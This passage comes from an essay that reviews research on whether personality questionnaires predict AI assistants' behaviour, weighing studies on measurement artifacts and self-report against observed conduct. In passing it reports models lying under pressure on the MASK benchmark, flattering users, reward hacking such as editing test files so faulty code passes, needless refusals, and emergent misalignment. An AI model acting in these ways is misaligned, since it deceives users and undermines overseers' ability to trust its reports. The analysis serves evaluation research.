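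Three quite different models gave nearly the same scores because they all answered for characters described in the same biographies. If the scores had measured something in GPT-4, changing the model should have changed them. One biography describes Maggie Dupont, a kind and patient pet carer who has "a manipulative side" and sometimes tricks people into doing what she wants. Any competent reader would expect her to score lower on honesty than a character whose worst fault is competitiveness, so her score reveals little about the model that answered for her.

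The factor also depended on the biographies, since it did not appear in the set of mostly professional characters with only mild faults. The study shows that GPT-4 had learned which words for dishonesty belong together. To find out whether assistants differ in honesty-humility, researchers have to question them without assigning them characters to play.

### Running the questionnaire again

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues used a test framework called PERSIST to give models two questionnaires. One had 44 statements on the Big Five, and the other had 27 on the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Machiavellianism, a tendency towards cynical manipulation, is close in content to low honesty-humility. Most of the models were open ones from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The researchers put the statements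 in 250 different orders and tried 100 rewordings. In the main tests, they set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words.

Changing only the order of the statements changed the models' answers. Larger models were more consistent, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights) had standard deviations above 0.3 on individual statements. A model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3, so a figure near this can come from an occasional one-point change. If the variation in ten statements were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of only about 0.1. Among people, honesty-humility scores have a standard deviation of around 0.6, judging by the range in the sample feedback that Lee and Ashton publish. But a change of order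 can push many answers in the same direction, and averaging then reduces the variation less. Tosato and colleagues report that reordering could cause large shifts in whole trait scores.

They also found that models usually gave more variable answers when they reasoned in writing first than the same or similar models did without reasoning. This held for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers attribute it to models writing a different justification each time, which then leads them to a different answer. Keeping earlier answers in the conversation made models below 50 billion parameters less consistent and larger models more consistent.

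A newer study found much steadier scores. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, five times each in English and Chinese. Answers differed much less between runs of one model than between models. A classifier trained on the other runs could identify which model had produced a run 81–83% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. When it was trained on one language and tested on the other, its best results were 73% and 78%.

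Differences in method help reconcile the two studies. Shao and colleagues sent each statement in a separate request, so earlier answers and question order could not affect the response, and they didn't turn on any reasoning mode. Both choices removed sources of variation that Tosato and colleagues had deliberately kept. When Shao and colleagues reworded the instruction without changing its meaning, some models' answers changed noticeably, while those of the two GPT-5.4 models changed little. However, the second round took place two months later, and the models may have been updated in between. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also reports fairly stable profiles, with scores for personality traits steadier than those for psychiatric symptoms.

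Recent models' scores are therefore repeatable if the procedure stays the same, but an assistant at work doesn't get the same procedure every time. Changing the questionnaire can affect scores more than changing the order of its statements. In *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Bhandari, Naseem and colleagues (2025) gave five questionnaires to GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and three small Llama models. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.4 for neuroticism on one Big Five questionnaire and 1.6 on another, so the same model could seem slightly anxious or remarkably calm depending on the questionnaire. One of the five questionnaires was the 100-item HEXACO, but the paper reports only the Big Five traits and so includes no honesty-humility scores.

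### Agreeing with everything

Repeatable scores can still be meaningless. Suppose a questionnaire has four statements on sincerity and four on greed avoidance, each answered from 1 to 5. Two of the sincerity statements and three of the greed-avoidance statements are reversed, so the scorer subtracts the answers to those from 6. One model answers 4 to everything, and another always gives the answer that people would approve of.

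| Model's habit | Sincerity | Greed avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Answers 4 to everything | (4 + 4 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 3.0 | (4 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 2.5 |
| Gives the approved answer | (5 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 4 = 5.0 | (5 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 4 = 5.0 |

The first model seems greedier than it is insincere, but the half-point difference comes entirely from the extra reversed statement. The model would get exactly the same scores if it took the questionnaire again next week. Psychologists call the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of what they say acquiescence, and questionnaires include reversed statements partly to expose it.

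In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) measured how much answering habits contribute to the differences between models. They tested 56 post-trained models (46 open and ten proprietary), including models from the Claude and GPT-5.4 families. Five of the open models each gave the same number for all 300 statements of a Big Five questionnaire.

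Their method separates the raw answers to ordinary statements, with average F, from the raw answers to reversed ones, with average R. On a scale with a midpoint of 3,

trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

A model that always answers 4 has F = 4 and R = 4. This gives a trait estimate of 3 and a bias of 1 for both facets in the example, so the false difference between sincerity and greed avoidance disappears.

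The correlation between F and R across respondents shows whether trait or bias accounts for more of the differences. If people differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F will have a low R, and the correlation will be negative. If they differ mainly in how readily they agree, F and R will rise and fall together. For neuroticism the correlation was −.82 among 20,993 people and +.68 among the models. With ρ for that correlation, the share of the differences due to bias is

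(1 + ρ)/2

which is 9% for the people and 84% for the models. Over all five traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the differences between people and 81–90% of the differences between models. It ran in both directions, since some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end.

This also undermines alpha as evidence. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 personality and risk measures, some with no reversed items and some with half their items reversed. On measures with few or no reversed items, the models' alphas were between .85 and .96, which would normally count as good to excellent. On balanced measures, the average correlation between items fell to about zero. Across the 29 measures, the proportion of reversed items correlated −.95 with internal consistency in the models, compared with −.41 in people.

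Serapio-García and colleagues had found high alphas on a 300-statement Big Five questionnaire that Meyer and colleagues describe as nearly balanced. Agreement bias can't easily produce a high alpha on a balanced questionnaire, so the earlier result probably does reflect the content of the statements. Both findings can hold because Serapio-García and colleagues compared one model in 1,250 guises, whereas Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models without any biography. An employer choosing between assistants needs a comparison between models, and in that comparison the statements did not group by trait as they do in people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues had already disputed whether human personality tests are valid for models in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2024).

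The finding is weaker for the best assistants than for models in general. Most of the 56 models were fairly small, and the open ones had a median size of 7.5 billion parameters. On Meyer and colleagues' index of bias across measures, the proprietary models averaged .23 and the open ones .48, compared with .09 for the average human profile. Only ten models were proprietary, which is too few for a firm conclusion about that group. None of the 29 measures was a HEXACO scale, so the figures aren't estimates for honesty-humility.

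### Giving the approved answer

The model in the example that always gives the approved answer is harder to detect, because F = 5 and R = 1 give a trait estimate of 5 and a bias of zero. Balanced statements expose a model that agrees with everything, but they can't distinguish a model that has every virtue from one that only gives virtuous answers. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their method counts socially desirable answers as part of the trait.

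Recent models tend to describe themselves as having traits people admire. Most of the nine models in Shao and colleagues' study described themselves as conscientious, agreeable, emotionally stable and opposed to causing harm. Kimi-K2 was a partial exception, with the highest scores for dominance and opposition to equality. Tosato and colleagues found that larger models scored higher on these admired traits and lower on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, sometimes outside the usual human range. The larger models' scores may also be steadier partly because answers near the end of the scale have little room to vary.

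Mercer and colleagues saw a similar tendency in responses to individual words. Some of GPT-4's characters accepted both "impressionable" and "unimpressionable" as descriptions of themselves, explaining the first as openness to new ideas and the second as not being easily swayed. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, but together they suggest that the characters interpreted each word in a flattering sense.

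Shao and colleagues attribute the shared pattern to post-training and the norms under which companies deploy their models. That seems likely, but it doesn't explain what the training changed. A model could score 5.0 for sincerity because its developers rewarded honest conduct or because they rewarded honest-sounding answers. Only a record of the model's behaviour could show which they had rewarded, and Contreras's human raters have already shown that self-descriptions may match behaviour poorly.

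### Luxury cars and stolen money

A model could disagree with the greed-avoidance statement about being seen in a very expensive car because it doesn't care about status, because it has no body, or because a modest person would disagree. The score is the same in all three cases, but only the first reason concerns greed.

The fairness statement about stealing a million dollars without being caught is a little better, because some agents have access to payment systems and may be able to act where nobody is checking. But an assistant can't spend the money, so it gives up nothing by refusing. "I would change a log file if nobody would ever look at it" would test the same willingness to cheat in a situation that an agent could face.

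Models sometimes decline to respond to statements that don't fit them. In Shao and colleagues' study, 13.3% of the statements had no valid answer after up to five attempts. The rate was 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and every model gave fewer valid answers in English than in Chinese. These figures include refusals and garbled replies as well as objections that a statement doesn't apply to an AI system.

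Models left about a quarter of the statements on emotional stability and extraversion unanswered, but fewer than 3.4% of those on dominance, sadistic impulses and moral disengagement (making excuses for wrongdoing). Statements about feelings in social situations seem harder for models to answer than statements about cruelty. On a HEXACO questionnaire, which the study did not include, a model might likewise answer more of the statements about fairness than of those about luxury.

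Unanswered statements can distort a model's score. Shao and colleagues averaged whatever valid answers remained in a scale, even if there was only one, so a model that skipped three of the four greed-avoidance statements would be scored on the fourth alone. Researchers can instead press the model until it picks a number, but that number may be meaningless.

The obvious remedy is to rewrite the statements, though rewording one about an expensive car still leaves it about a car. Bhandari and colleagues had GPT-4o reword all five of their questionnaires for a different reason. Models may have seen the published versions in training and learned how people usually answer. They checked each new statement with a program that scores similarity of meaning, and a person supervised further rewriting where needed. Such programs can rate a sentence and its opposite as similar, which is a serious weakness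 when half the statements in a scale may be reversed.

Tosato and colleagues also changed the content of the statements, turning "I'll say anything to get what I want" into "Truth is secondary to reaching a goal", which could apply to an assistant under pressure to complete a task. Answers to the new questionnaires varied about as much as answers to the old ones, so unsuitable statements can't be the whole cause of the instability. Tosato and colleagues warn that nobody has validated the new versions as thoroughly as the originals.

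Greed avoidance would be harder to adapt to AI assistants than sincerity or fairness. A statement about wanting more computing power or a higher evaluation score would make sense for an assistant, but researchers would have to show that answers to it correlate with answers about sincerity and fairness. Researchers found the link between wanting luxury and being willing to cheat in thousands of people's answers, and they can't assume that a new set of statements for assistants will show the same link.

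## Whether a model's self-description predicts its behaviour

Even a questionnaire written for assistants would help an employer only if its scores predicted what an assistant does at work. A researcher can test this by comparing models' scores on the questionnaire with their behaviour on a separate task. Suppose three assistants score 4.5, 4.0 and 3.5 for sincerity, and each then comments on the same hundred poor business plans. If the first assistant praises the fewest plans and the third praises the most, the scores predict flattery, at least among those three.

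Researchers also make this comparison within a single model. They run the model many times under slightly different settings and check whether the runs with higher scores also show better behaviour. This test is less useful to someone choosing between products. It is also hard to pass, because if a model gives nearly the same answers every time, its scores vary too little to predict much about differences in its behaviour.

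### Big Five scores and behaviour

Han and colleagues tested 12 post-trained models. Six were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and six were large, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B. Each model answered a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, which covers self-control and sticking to goals. It then completed four kinds of task adapted from psychology experiments. The researchers ran each model 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

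| Behaviour | What the model did | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones | The number of cards |
| Social bias | Paired names from two social groups with good or bad words | How unevenly it paired them |
| Honesty | Answered factual questions, half of them involving invented things, and rated its confidence twice | Whether confidence matched accuracy, and whether the two ratings matched each other |
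| Sycophancy | Answered a moral dilemma, then answered again after seeing a user's opposing opinion | Whether it switched to the user's view |

About 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the usual threshold, so the self-descriptions and the behaviour were probably at least somewhat related. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, when chance would give 50%. In people, for example, extraversion goes with more risk-taking, and self-regulation with less stereotyping.

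The direction of the link between self-description and behaviour changed between tasks and between model families, so these results give no rule to apply to a new model. A link that ran opposite to expectation in every model would still be useful, because anyone using the score could reverse it.

The largest models did somewhat better. Counting all links, significant or not, 64% went in the same direction as in humans for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, compared with 43–50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Only the Qwen3 result was clearly above chance. With 12 models, the probability that at least one would reach that threshold by luck is roughly one in four, so this is only weak evidence that size helps.

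Han and colleagues also tried to change the self-description directly. They added an agreeable persona to the prompt, then checked whether they could tell from a run's scores that the persona had been there. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the run had the persona by about 52. The same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03, which was not significant. The prompt had made the models call themselves agreeable without making them give in to users more often. The wording of the persona mattered a little, since sycophancy had a significant effect with at least one of the three prompting methods, though a far smaller one than agreeableness did.

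None of this directly tests honesty-humility. The Big Five has no scale for it, and the honesty task measured calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy), which is weak evidence of willingness to deceive. Sycophancy is closer to the sincerity facet, which covers behaviour such as flattering a boss to get a pay rise, but switching sides on a moral dilemma is still a different behaviour.

### Questions written for language models

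The Big Five may have predicted so little because its human vocabulary misses the ways assistants differ, or because a model's self-description contains hardly any information about its behaviour. The 300 items Contreras wrote about assistants' own habits help distinguish these explanations.

He started from 12 kinds of behaviour that earlier research had found to vary between models, including needless refusals and agreeing with users to please them. The five factors that emerged from the models' answers were:

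- responsiveness, or engaging with the request and adapting to it
- deference, or staying within the request and withholding judgement
- guardedness, or caution and refusing ambiguous requests
- boldness, or giving original and opinionated answers
- verbosity, or adding preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help.

To observe behaviour, he gave each of the 25 models 20 ordinary requests, five times each. People rated 300 of the 2,500 responses. Three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each rated all the responses except those from their own developer's models. The table shows how closely the three sources agreed about the models.

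| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and AI judges agreed more about guardedness than about any other factor, so the models evidently differ in how cautious they are. Their self-descriptions don't reflect this difference. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as 1.98 standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

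Verbosity was the partial exception. Models' self-reported verbosity correlated at .40 with human ratings, about 71% of the highest value that such noisy ratings would allow. But it had almost no relation to the number of words a model wrote (.12). Contreras suggests that the models' answers track how much unrequested material, such as disclaimers, people notice, rather than length.

The result is strong evidence against the idea that better vocabulary would fix the problem. It doesn't prove that models lack information about their own behaviour because, as Contreras acknowledges, a questionnaire with five answer options may bring out a survey-taking persona that an ordinary request doesn't. This possibility makes little difference to an employer, who would use the same kind of questionnaire and get the same unhelpful scores.

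### The trouble with 25 models

A correlation based on 25 models is imprecise. Statisticians usually work out its margin of error by converting the correlation r to another scale:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

The 95% interval is then z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models, and the reverse conversion turns its two ends back into correlations. For a correlation of .09 and 25 models, the interval runs from −.32 to .47. That range includes zero, but also a correlation as strong as the one between honesty-humility and workplace deviance in people, which has an absolute value of .35.

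Contreras's overall conclusion is firmer than this because it rests on the average of five factors. His interval for that average is −.07 to .18, which rules out a moderate relationship across all five. A single trait could still have one, and his interval for verbosity alone was −.18 to .70.

He estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. The usual formula gives about 62 for a correlation of .35. Running each of the 25 models a thousand times would measure each one more exactly, but there would still be only 25 models to compare.

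The models aren't independent either. They came from 17 developers, four of which supplied several models each, often with similar training. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor changed considerably. Enlarging the sample is harder than recruiting more people for a psychology study, because researchers may run out of unrelated models.

### Agreement with AI judges

Self-reported responsiveness correlated .53 with AI judges' ratings but only .18 with people's ratings. Using AI judges to check self-descriptions would be much cheaper than paying people to read responses, but for responsiveness it would have made the questionnaire look more accurate than people's ratings suggest.

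The judges weren't simply wrong, since they agreed fairly well with people (.59). But if a single quality explained all three sets of scores, self-reports and people should have agreed more than they did. Let a, b and c be the strength with which that quality affects self-reports, judges and people. The three correlations are then ab, bc and ac, and

ab × bc = b² × ac

Since b² can't exceed 1, ac must be at least as large as the product of ab and bc, which is about .31 here. The observed value of ac is lower, at .18, which suggests that self-reports and AI judges have something in common that people don't share. With so few models, though, the difference could be due to chance.

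Similar training may be the source of that common element. Developers train both the tested models and the judges to write like a good assistant, so a judge may favour the same qualities that a model claims for itself. Contreras found that length, formatting and enthusiastic punctuation didn't explain the agreement. He did find a clear bias in the judges' verbosity ratings, which correlated .87 with word count, compared with .44 for people's ratings.

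### Self-description as a product of training

Contreras argues that the gap arises because post-training shapes how models describe themselves without making their behaviour match. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) offer some support for the first part of this explanation in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*. They asked 22 models to rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposites, such as "obedient" and "rebellious", and compared the profiles with people's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. The commercial models' nearest matches included Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, and Janet, the helpful artificial being in *The Good Place*.

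Prama and colleagues also collected the traits that developers emphasise in their own documents, such as obedience and caution for OpenAI and kindness and honesty for Anthropic. They then point to known failures that contradict the models' self-ratings, such as invented facts from models that rate themselves as precise. These failures are common to language models in general, though, and the researchers didn't test whether the models that rated themselves most precise invented the fewest facts. Their work is therefore better evidence about where self-descriptions come from than about whether they predict behaviour.

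*Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise models for self-consistency, proposes training on the match between a model's self-description and its behaviour. A model would get credit when the trait it claims describes what it does in a particular task. Developers could meet that goal by changing either the self-description or the behaviour. An assistant that cheats and says that it cheats would pass, and an employer would have good reason to prefer it to one that cheats and claims to be honest. But the training would have to work for tasks outside the training set.

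### Closer matches

Broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too, so Kocielnik and colleagues tried narrower questions. They asked, for example, whether a model intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, rather than whether it is cautious in general. They drew on the theory of planned behaviour, in which a person's intention to do a specific thing is the main predictor of whether they will do it. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47.

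The researchers tested 11 models on versions of Han and colleagues' tasks and compared runs within each model. The task came either in the same conversation as the self-report questions or in a new one. The table gives the average correlation between the most relevant self-report and the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | .67 | .53 |
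| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 |
| Social bias | −.59 | −.66 |

Within one conversation, the pooled correlation for the first three behaviours was .40, within the usual human range. That figure also includes some self-report measures that the table leaves out. For Big Five scores, the correlation was no higher than .07 on the same three tasks, so much of the earlier failure seems to come from questions that were too broad.

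The result for separate conversations matters more to an employer, because an assistant processing invoices won't have its completed questionnaire in the same conversation. The correlation for sycophancy disappeared when the conversations were separate. The models' answers about sycophancy were fairly similar in the two arrangements (a correlation of .59), but their actual sycophancy in one was unrelated to their sycophancy in the other (−.02). Answering the questions had apparently influenced the behaviour they were supposed to predict.

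Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. The correlation for Qwen 235B, which had done best in Han and colleagues' study, fell from .72 to −.14.

For social bias, self-description has a stable correlation with behaviour, but in the wrong direction. Runs in which a model stated a stronger intention to avoid bias produced more stereotyped pairings. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias can show a similar pattern. The result counts against screening assistants for bias by asking about their intentions.

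Calibrated confidence is the most encouraging case because most of its correlation remained after the separation. It is also the task labelled "honesty", so the earlier caution applies.

*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found a partial match between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour. The study recorded how 18 models handled 86 everyday office and household requests from a simulated user, and classified each model's behaviour on 23 habits, such as whether it asks questions before giving its first answer, only afterwards, at both points or never. When asked how they usually behave, the models gave answers that matched their most common observed behaviour on only about half of the habits. Some of those matches may not require self-knowledge, because a model can describe itself correctly by describing assistants in general if nearly all of them share a habit.

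Self-descriptions matched behaviour most closely in models that researchers had deliberately made worse. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, can make it harmful in unrelated conversations, which is called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models in this state described themselves as more harmful, and their self-ratings moved back when further training repaired their behaviour. This pattern was strong in models trained on trivia and weaker in those trained on code, which often produced irrelevant output.

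That finding shows that self-description can track behaviour under some conditions, but those conditions were favourable because a damaged model differs greatly from a repaired one. Most assistants on the market describe themselves as kind and conscientious, and an employer needs to detect much smaller differences among them. Self-ratings might identify an assistant that has gone badly wrong and still be useless for choosing between two ordinary ones.

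### The missing test of honesty-humility

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published study that correlates models' honesty-humility scores with how often they cheat or lie. The nearest is *Your LLM, Your Style*, which includes all four facets of the trait among 20 patterns of behaviour. Its 3,200 scenarios each offer two courses of action, intended to be equally sensible so that models couldn't just pick the more respectable one. In the fairness scenarios, one option is to take an unfair advantage when detection is unlikely, for instance by keeping money or accepting credit that belongs to someone else, and the other is to turn the advantage down.

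On a scale from 0 to 100, models' questionnaire scores differed by an average of 22.7 points from how often the same models chose each kind of option. The gap was at least 40 points in a fifth of the comparisons. These figures cover all 20 patterns, including impulsiveness and appetite for risk, so they aren't estimates for honesty-humility.

A gap in points between scores and choices also doesn't show whether the scores predict behaviour. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 for fairness and choose the fair option in 60%, 50% and 40% of scenarios. The gap is 30 points for every model, yet the questionnaire ranks them correctly, so an employer could use it to pick the fairest. To judge whether scores predict behaviour, we would need to correlate scores with choices for each facet, across many more models than the nine in that comparison.

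*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) provides a better measure of behaviour. It tests whether models lie under pressure and scores this separately from whether they know the facts. Most of the leading models it covered were dishonest more than a third of the time, and models with more accurate knowledge weren't necessarily more honest. Its appendix includes a comparison with self-reported lying, but lying is narrower than a personality trait. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that many models admitted to earlier dishonest answers when asked. Such admissions may help an investigator, but they come too late for somebody deciding which assistant to use.

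Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, trained models on questionnaire items about narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and found that the models' behaviour changed as well. In people, these three traits share a core of low honesty-humility and low agreeableness. Because the models had been deliberately altered, the experiment can't show whether an ordinary assistant's honesty-humility score predicts its behaviour.

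To test directly whether self-description predicts behaviour, researchers would give the honesty-humility items to 60 or more models, in fresh conversations, and then count how often each model lied or cheated on tasks that allowed both. They would need to report the four facets separately, because fairness might predict cheating even if greed avoidance predicted nothing. Finding 60 sufficiently different models would probably be harder than running the test.

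## Whether honest behaviour is consistent across situations

Honesty-humility could describe AI assistants even if their self-descriptions are worthless. People also misjudge their own honesty, but their colleagues may still have a good idea of who pads expense claims. A trait requires consistent behaviour, though, so an assistant that is more honest than its competitors in one situation should usually be more honest in others. Otherwise, seeing an assistant admit that its code failed a test would not help an employer predict whether it will flatter customers.

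### Schoolchildren who cheat

Psychologists have argued about this kind of consistency in people for almost a century. For *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. In some tests, the children marked their own papers without knowing that the researchers had already recorded their original answers. In others, they had to make pencil marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, which is so difficult that children with high scores had almost certainly peeked.

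Hartshorne and May found that whether a child cheated on one test only weakly predicted whether the same child cheated on another, with correlations between single tests averaging about .23. They concluded that honest behaviour depends mostly on the particular situation rather than on one general trait. For example, a child might copy answers in arithmetic but never steal a coin.

Seymour Epstein and other psychologists later replied that a single test is a poor measure of anything. A child may cheat one day because a neighbour's paper is in full view and stay honest the next because the teacher is watching. Over many tests such accidents tend to cancel out, while a lasting tendency doesn't. The Spearman–Brown formula, which is the earlier formula for Cronbach's alpha with tests in place of statements, shows how much averaging helps. For ten tests that correlate at .23, it gives a reliability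 of

(10 × .23) / (1 + 9 × .23) = 2.30 / 3.07 ≈ .75

If the children took two different sets of ten tests, their average scores on the two sets should therefore correlate at about .75. That is high enough to indicate a stable tendency, even though a child's result on any one test only weakly predicts their result on another.

But averaging doesn't make the next act easy to predict. Under the same assumptions, the average of ten tests would correlate with an eleventh test at only √(.75 × .23), or about .42. An employer whose assistant processes thousands of invoices may care mainly about the average, but a good average is much less reassuring if one fraudulent payment could ruin the company.

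The formula also assumes that the added tests are as varied as the original ones. Running one test on a language model ten thousand times gives a very precise result for that test and almost no information about other situations. Researchers can easily make this mistake with models, because repeating a test takes much less work than writing a new one.

### The four facets in an assistant's work

To test consistency in assistants, researchers first have to decide which behaviours count as high or low honesty-humility. The table gives a possible behaviour for each facet.

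| Facet | Behaviour that would indicate a low level | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Cheating on a test or faking the result of a task | Well |
| Sincerity | Flattering users | Partly |
| Modesty | Overstating its abilities or what it has done | Poorly |
| Greed avoidance | Acquiring money, computing power or access that a task doesn't need | Poorly |

Fairness is the facet of honesty-humility with the closest match in AI assistants' behaviour. An assistant that edits a test file so that its faulty code passes has cheated in much the same way as Hartshorne and May's pupils did.

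Flattery is harder to classify. Insincere people flatter to get something, but an assistant may flatter only because its training rewarded agreement, which could be closer to excessive agreeableness. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that how agreeable a model's persona is predicts how sycophantic the model is. If so, a more agreeable assistant would be less sincere, whereas agreeable people tend to score higher on honesty-humility.

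Flattery arguably belongs with cheating, too. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) classifies sycophancy as a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in training in ways its developers didn't intend. A model can exploit the people who rate its answers by flattering them, or the automatic tests that score its work by cheating. But despite this common origin, the same models may not do both, because a developer might fix its tests without addressing its raters' preference for flattery.

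Modesty and greed avoidance are harder to apply to AI assistants. An immodest person expects special treatment, whereas an assistant that claims to have checked every figure when it checked only half is either lying or mistaken. A greedy person enjoys luxury or status, but an agent that takes extra computing power may only be trying to finish its job, as a conscientious worker might book a larger meeting room to be safe.

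### Consistency across 3,200 scenarios

In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu and colleagues also used their two-option scenarios to test consistency. For each of the 20 patterns of behaviour, they had 40 scenarios in each of four formats. In the first-person format, a model says what it would do. In one advice format, it advises a user on an everyday matter, and in the other, it recommends how to handle a task. In the task format, it receives the material and does the work.

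The scenarios stay fairly close to the human meanings of the facets. A model low in sincerity fakes enthusiasm or agreement to win a favour, and one low in modesty shows off its credentials to get special treatment. The scenarios for greed avoidance are still about luxury and prestige, and none mentions surplus computing power.

The models came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, open models much weaker than the leading assistants of 2026. Each model's profile consists of 20 percentages, one for each pattern, showing how often it chose a particular kind of option. To test whether the profiles were repeatable, Liu and colleagues randomly split the 40 scenarios for each pattern into two halves and correlated the profiles from each half. Within a format, the average correlation was .93, or .96 after a Spearman–Brown correction for using half as many scenarios.

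Profiles were less similar across formats. The average correlation was .76, and for individual models it ranged from .37 to .97. The two advice formats had the highest correlation, at .89, while first-person choices and tasks correlated at only .63. Measurement noise explains very little of this difference, since dividing .63 by the reliability of .96 raises it only to about .65. For a given model and pattern, the highest and lowest of the four formats differed by 23.4 percentage points on average.

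The weaker agreement between first-person choices and tasks is a problem for an employer, because first-person questions are the format most like a questionnaire and tasks are the format most like work. Even in the task format, the researchers scored the model's stated choice, not the work that followed. A model could choose a careful approach and then do the job carelessly without affecting its score.

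Hartshorne and May got their .23 by comparing children with each other, whereas Liu and colleagues got their .76 by comparing 20 behaviours within one model. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that models are more consistent than children. Suppose model A chooses the fair option in 80% of first-person scenarios and 70% of tasks, while model B chooses it in 70% of scenarios and 80% of tasks. Both take financial risks about 10% of the time in both formats. Each model has a consistent profile, because in both formats it chooses the fair option far more often than it takes financial risks. But an employer who used the first-person scenarios to pick the fairer model would pick the one that is less fair in tasks.

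A comparable test would correlate the models' fairness in one format with their fairness in another. The study's nine models are too few for that, because even an observed correlation of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −.66 to .66. The published averages also cover all 20 patterns, including organisation and thrill-seeking, so consistency could be higher or lower for the honesty-humility facets.

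The design of the options works well for testing organisation but less well for fairness. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the scenarios, with instructions to make both options reasonable and tempting, and each option includes a short reason phrased as a preference. The researchers then revised or removed scenarios that didn't fit. A sensible person might leave the groceries in their bags, but in the fairness scenario one option is to keep money that belongs to someone else. If the wording makes keeping the money seem acceptable, choosing that option shows little about dishonesty. If keeping the money still seems wrong, the model can pick the respectable answer, which the design was supposed to prevent.

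The results suggest that models often saw one option as more respectable. Before the researchers tried to change their behaviour, seven models chose the riskier or less honest option in only 21.3% of scenarios, compared with the roughly 50% expected if both options appealed equally. Some of that difference may reflect real caution. But no model gained anything by choosing the unfair option, whereas real temptation usually involves a reward for doing something one knows is wrong.

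### Lying under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* comes closer to real temptation by giving models a reason to say something false. Its 1,500 human-written examples include a request for a press statement that would read better with a false figure.

The testers also ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms. Consistent answers count as the model's belief. The testers then compare the statement under pressure (S), the belief (B) and the truth (T).

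- If S differs from B, the model lied.
- If B differs from T, the model was mistaken.

A model that believes the Great Wall of China was mainly symbolic, and says so under pressure, is mistaken but honest. Evasive replies don't count as lies. An AI judge works out what each reply claims, and its final verdicts matched human labels in 86.4% of 150 examples.

Lying rates were 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 44.5% for GPT-4o and 63.0% for Grok 2. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures don't show how often current assistants lie. They do show large differences between models, which are necessary for honesty to count as a trait.

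Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation .87) but less honest (−.60). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which also compared statements with beliefs, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 86% for accuracy and 69% for honesty. A test of factual knowledge would therefore be a poor way to choose an honest assistant.

The MASK researchers found that, averaged over all the models, none of the benchmark's six kinds of situation produced far more lies than the others. This doesn't show whether the same models lied in each kind. The averages could be similar even if one model invented statistics but refused to write disinformation, while another did the reverse.

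Lying on this benchmark also differs from lying by people low in honesty-humility, who lie for their own gain. A model that writes a false press statement is usually helping the user who asked for it. A high lying rate may partly reflect obedience, and an obedient model might well be honest for an employer who told it to be.

### Honesty defined for machines

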